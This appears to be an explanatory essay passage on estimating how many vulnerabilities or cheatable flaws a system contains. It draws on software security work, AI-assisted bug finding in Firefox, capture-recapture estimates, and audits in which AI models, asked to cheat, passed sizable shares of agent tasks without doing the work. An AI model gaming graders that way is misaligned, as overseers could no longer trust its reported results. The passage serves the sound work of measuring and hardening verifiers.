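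Software security has the same difficulty. In *Curves of Error*, the security researcher Geer points out that only some flaws create vulnerabilities, attackers exploit only some of those, and the public learns of only some of the exploits. Code at least has an obvious denominator, the number of lines. Geer (2019) uses figures of 40 flaws and 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, which would make one flaw in 400 a vulnerability. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a system made up of a drone, a doorstep and a customer.

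Search effort is a better denominator because it applies to any system. Slashdot's *Bug Bounties Don't Help If Bugs Never Run Out* proposes an "infinite bug threshold", the amount of effort, measured in dollars, that will always find another vulnerability in a product. The number of flaws is finite, but the manufacturer could never fix all those that can be found at that price. By this measure, a product with a threshold of $10 million is much safer than one with a threshold of $100.

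The count also depends on who or what is searching. One AI model helped Mozilla find 22 security bugs in its Firefox browser. A stronger model then found 271, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and better techniques for using them. Any estimate of defect density therefore needs to include the date of the search and a description of the searcher. Mozilla also says that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all, which may be true of a browser whose source code they own.

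Two independent searches can even give an estimate of what both have missed. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrows the method from biologists who count frogs in a pond. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are in both lists, the total is roughly

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose two teams look for ways to fake the same vehicle test. One finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 20, of which the teams have found 16. The method assumes that all the ways are equally easy to find. If both teams mainly find the easy ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

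Software researchers have measured the share of tasks that AI models can pass by cheating. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading AI models to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks without seeing the grading code. The models found a way to pass 409 of them, or 22%, without doing the work. On one widely used test, Terminal Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. Some tasks had several independent flaws. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites another audit, which found 323 exploitable tasks among 1,968, or 16%.

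Unlike a list of attacks, these audits report how many tasks the search failed on. By contrast, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports 219 flaws in ten sets of tests for AI agents, but that total is hard to interpret without knowing how many places the search examined.

The audits are still weak evidence about physical sensors. In a computer task, the agent often works on the same machine that holds the files its grader will read, like a drone that can edit its own report. A comparable study of physical systems would choose measurement systems at random, give each search the same budget and the access a working agent would have, and report the searches that failed. It would count a trick only if it took less effort than the task and passed a realistic inspection.

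The density of vulnerabilities probably varies a great deal between systems. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Schneier's view that vulnerabilities are plentiful but unevenly distributed, and mentions two specialists who consider medical devices dense with them. Errata Security (2016) argues that vulnerabilities are sparse but code is dense. A few famous products become secure because experts search them thoroughly, while people keep writing code that nobody searches. Physical measurement may be similar, since experts have studied GPS for decades but probably very few have studied the oil-temperature probe at a vehicle inspection station.

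Wan and colleagues report that no shared benchmark yet compares how exploitable different verifiers for robots are. They propose a test that doesn't need one, which measures the share of attempts that passed the verifier used in training but are rejected by a panel of verifiers that played no part in it. But if the whole panel judges images from the same camera, a package that only appears to be on the doorstep could fool every member, so at least one would need a view from a different position.
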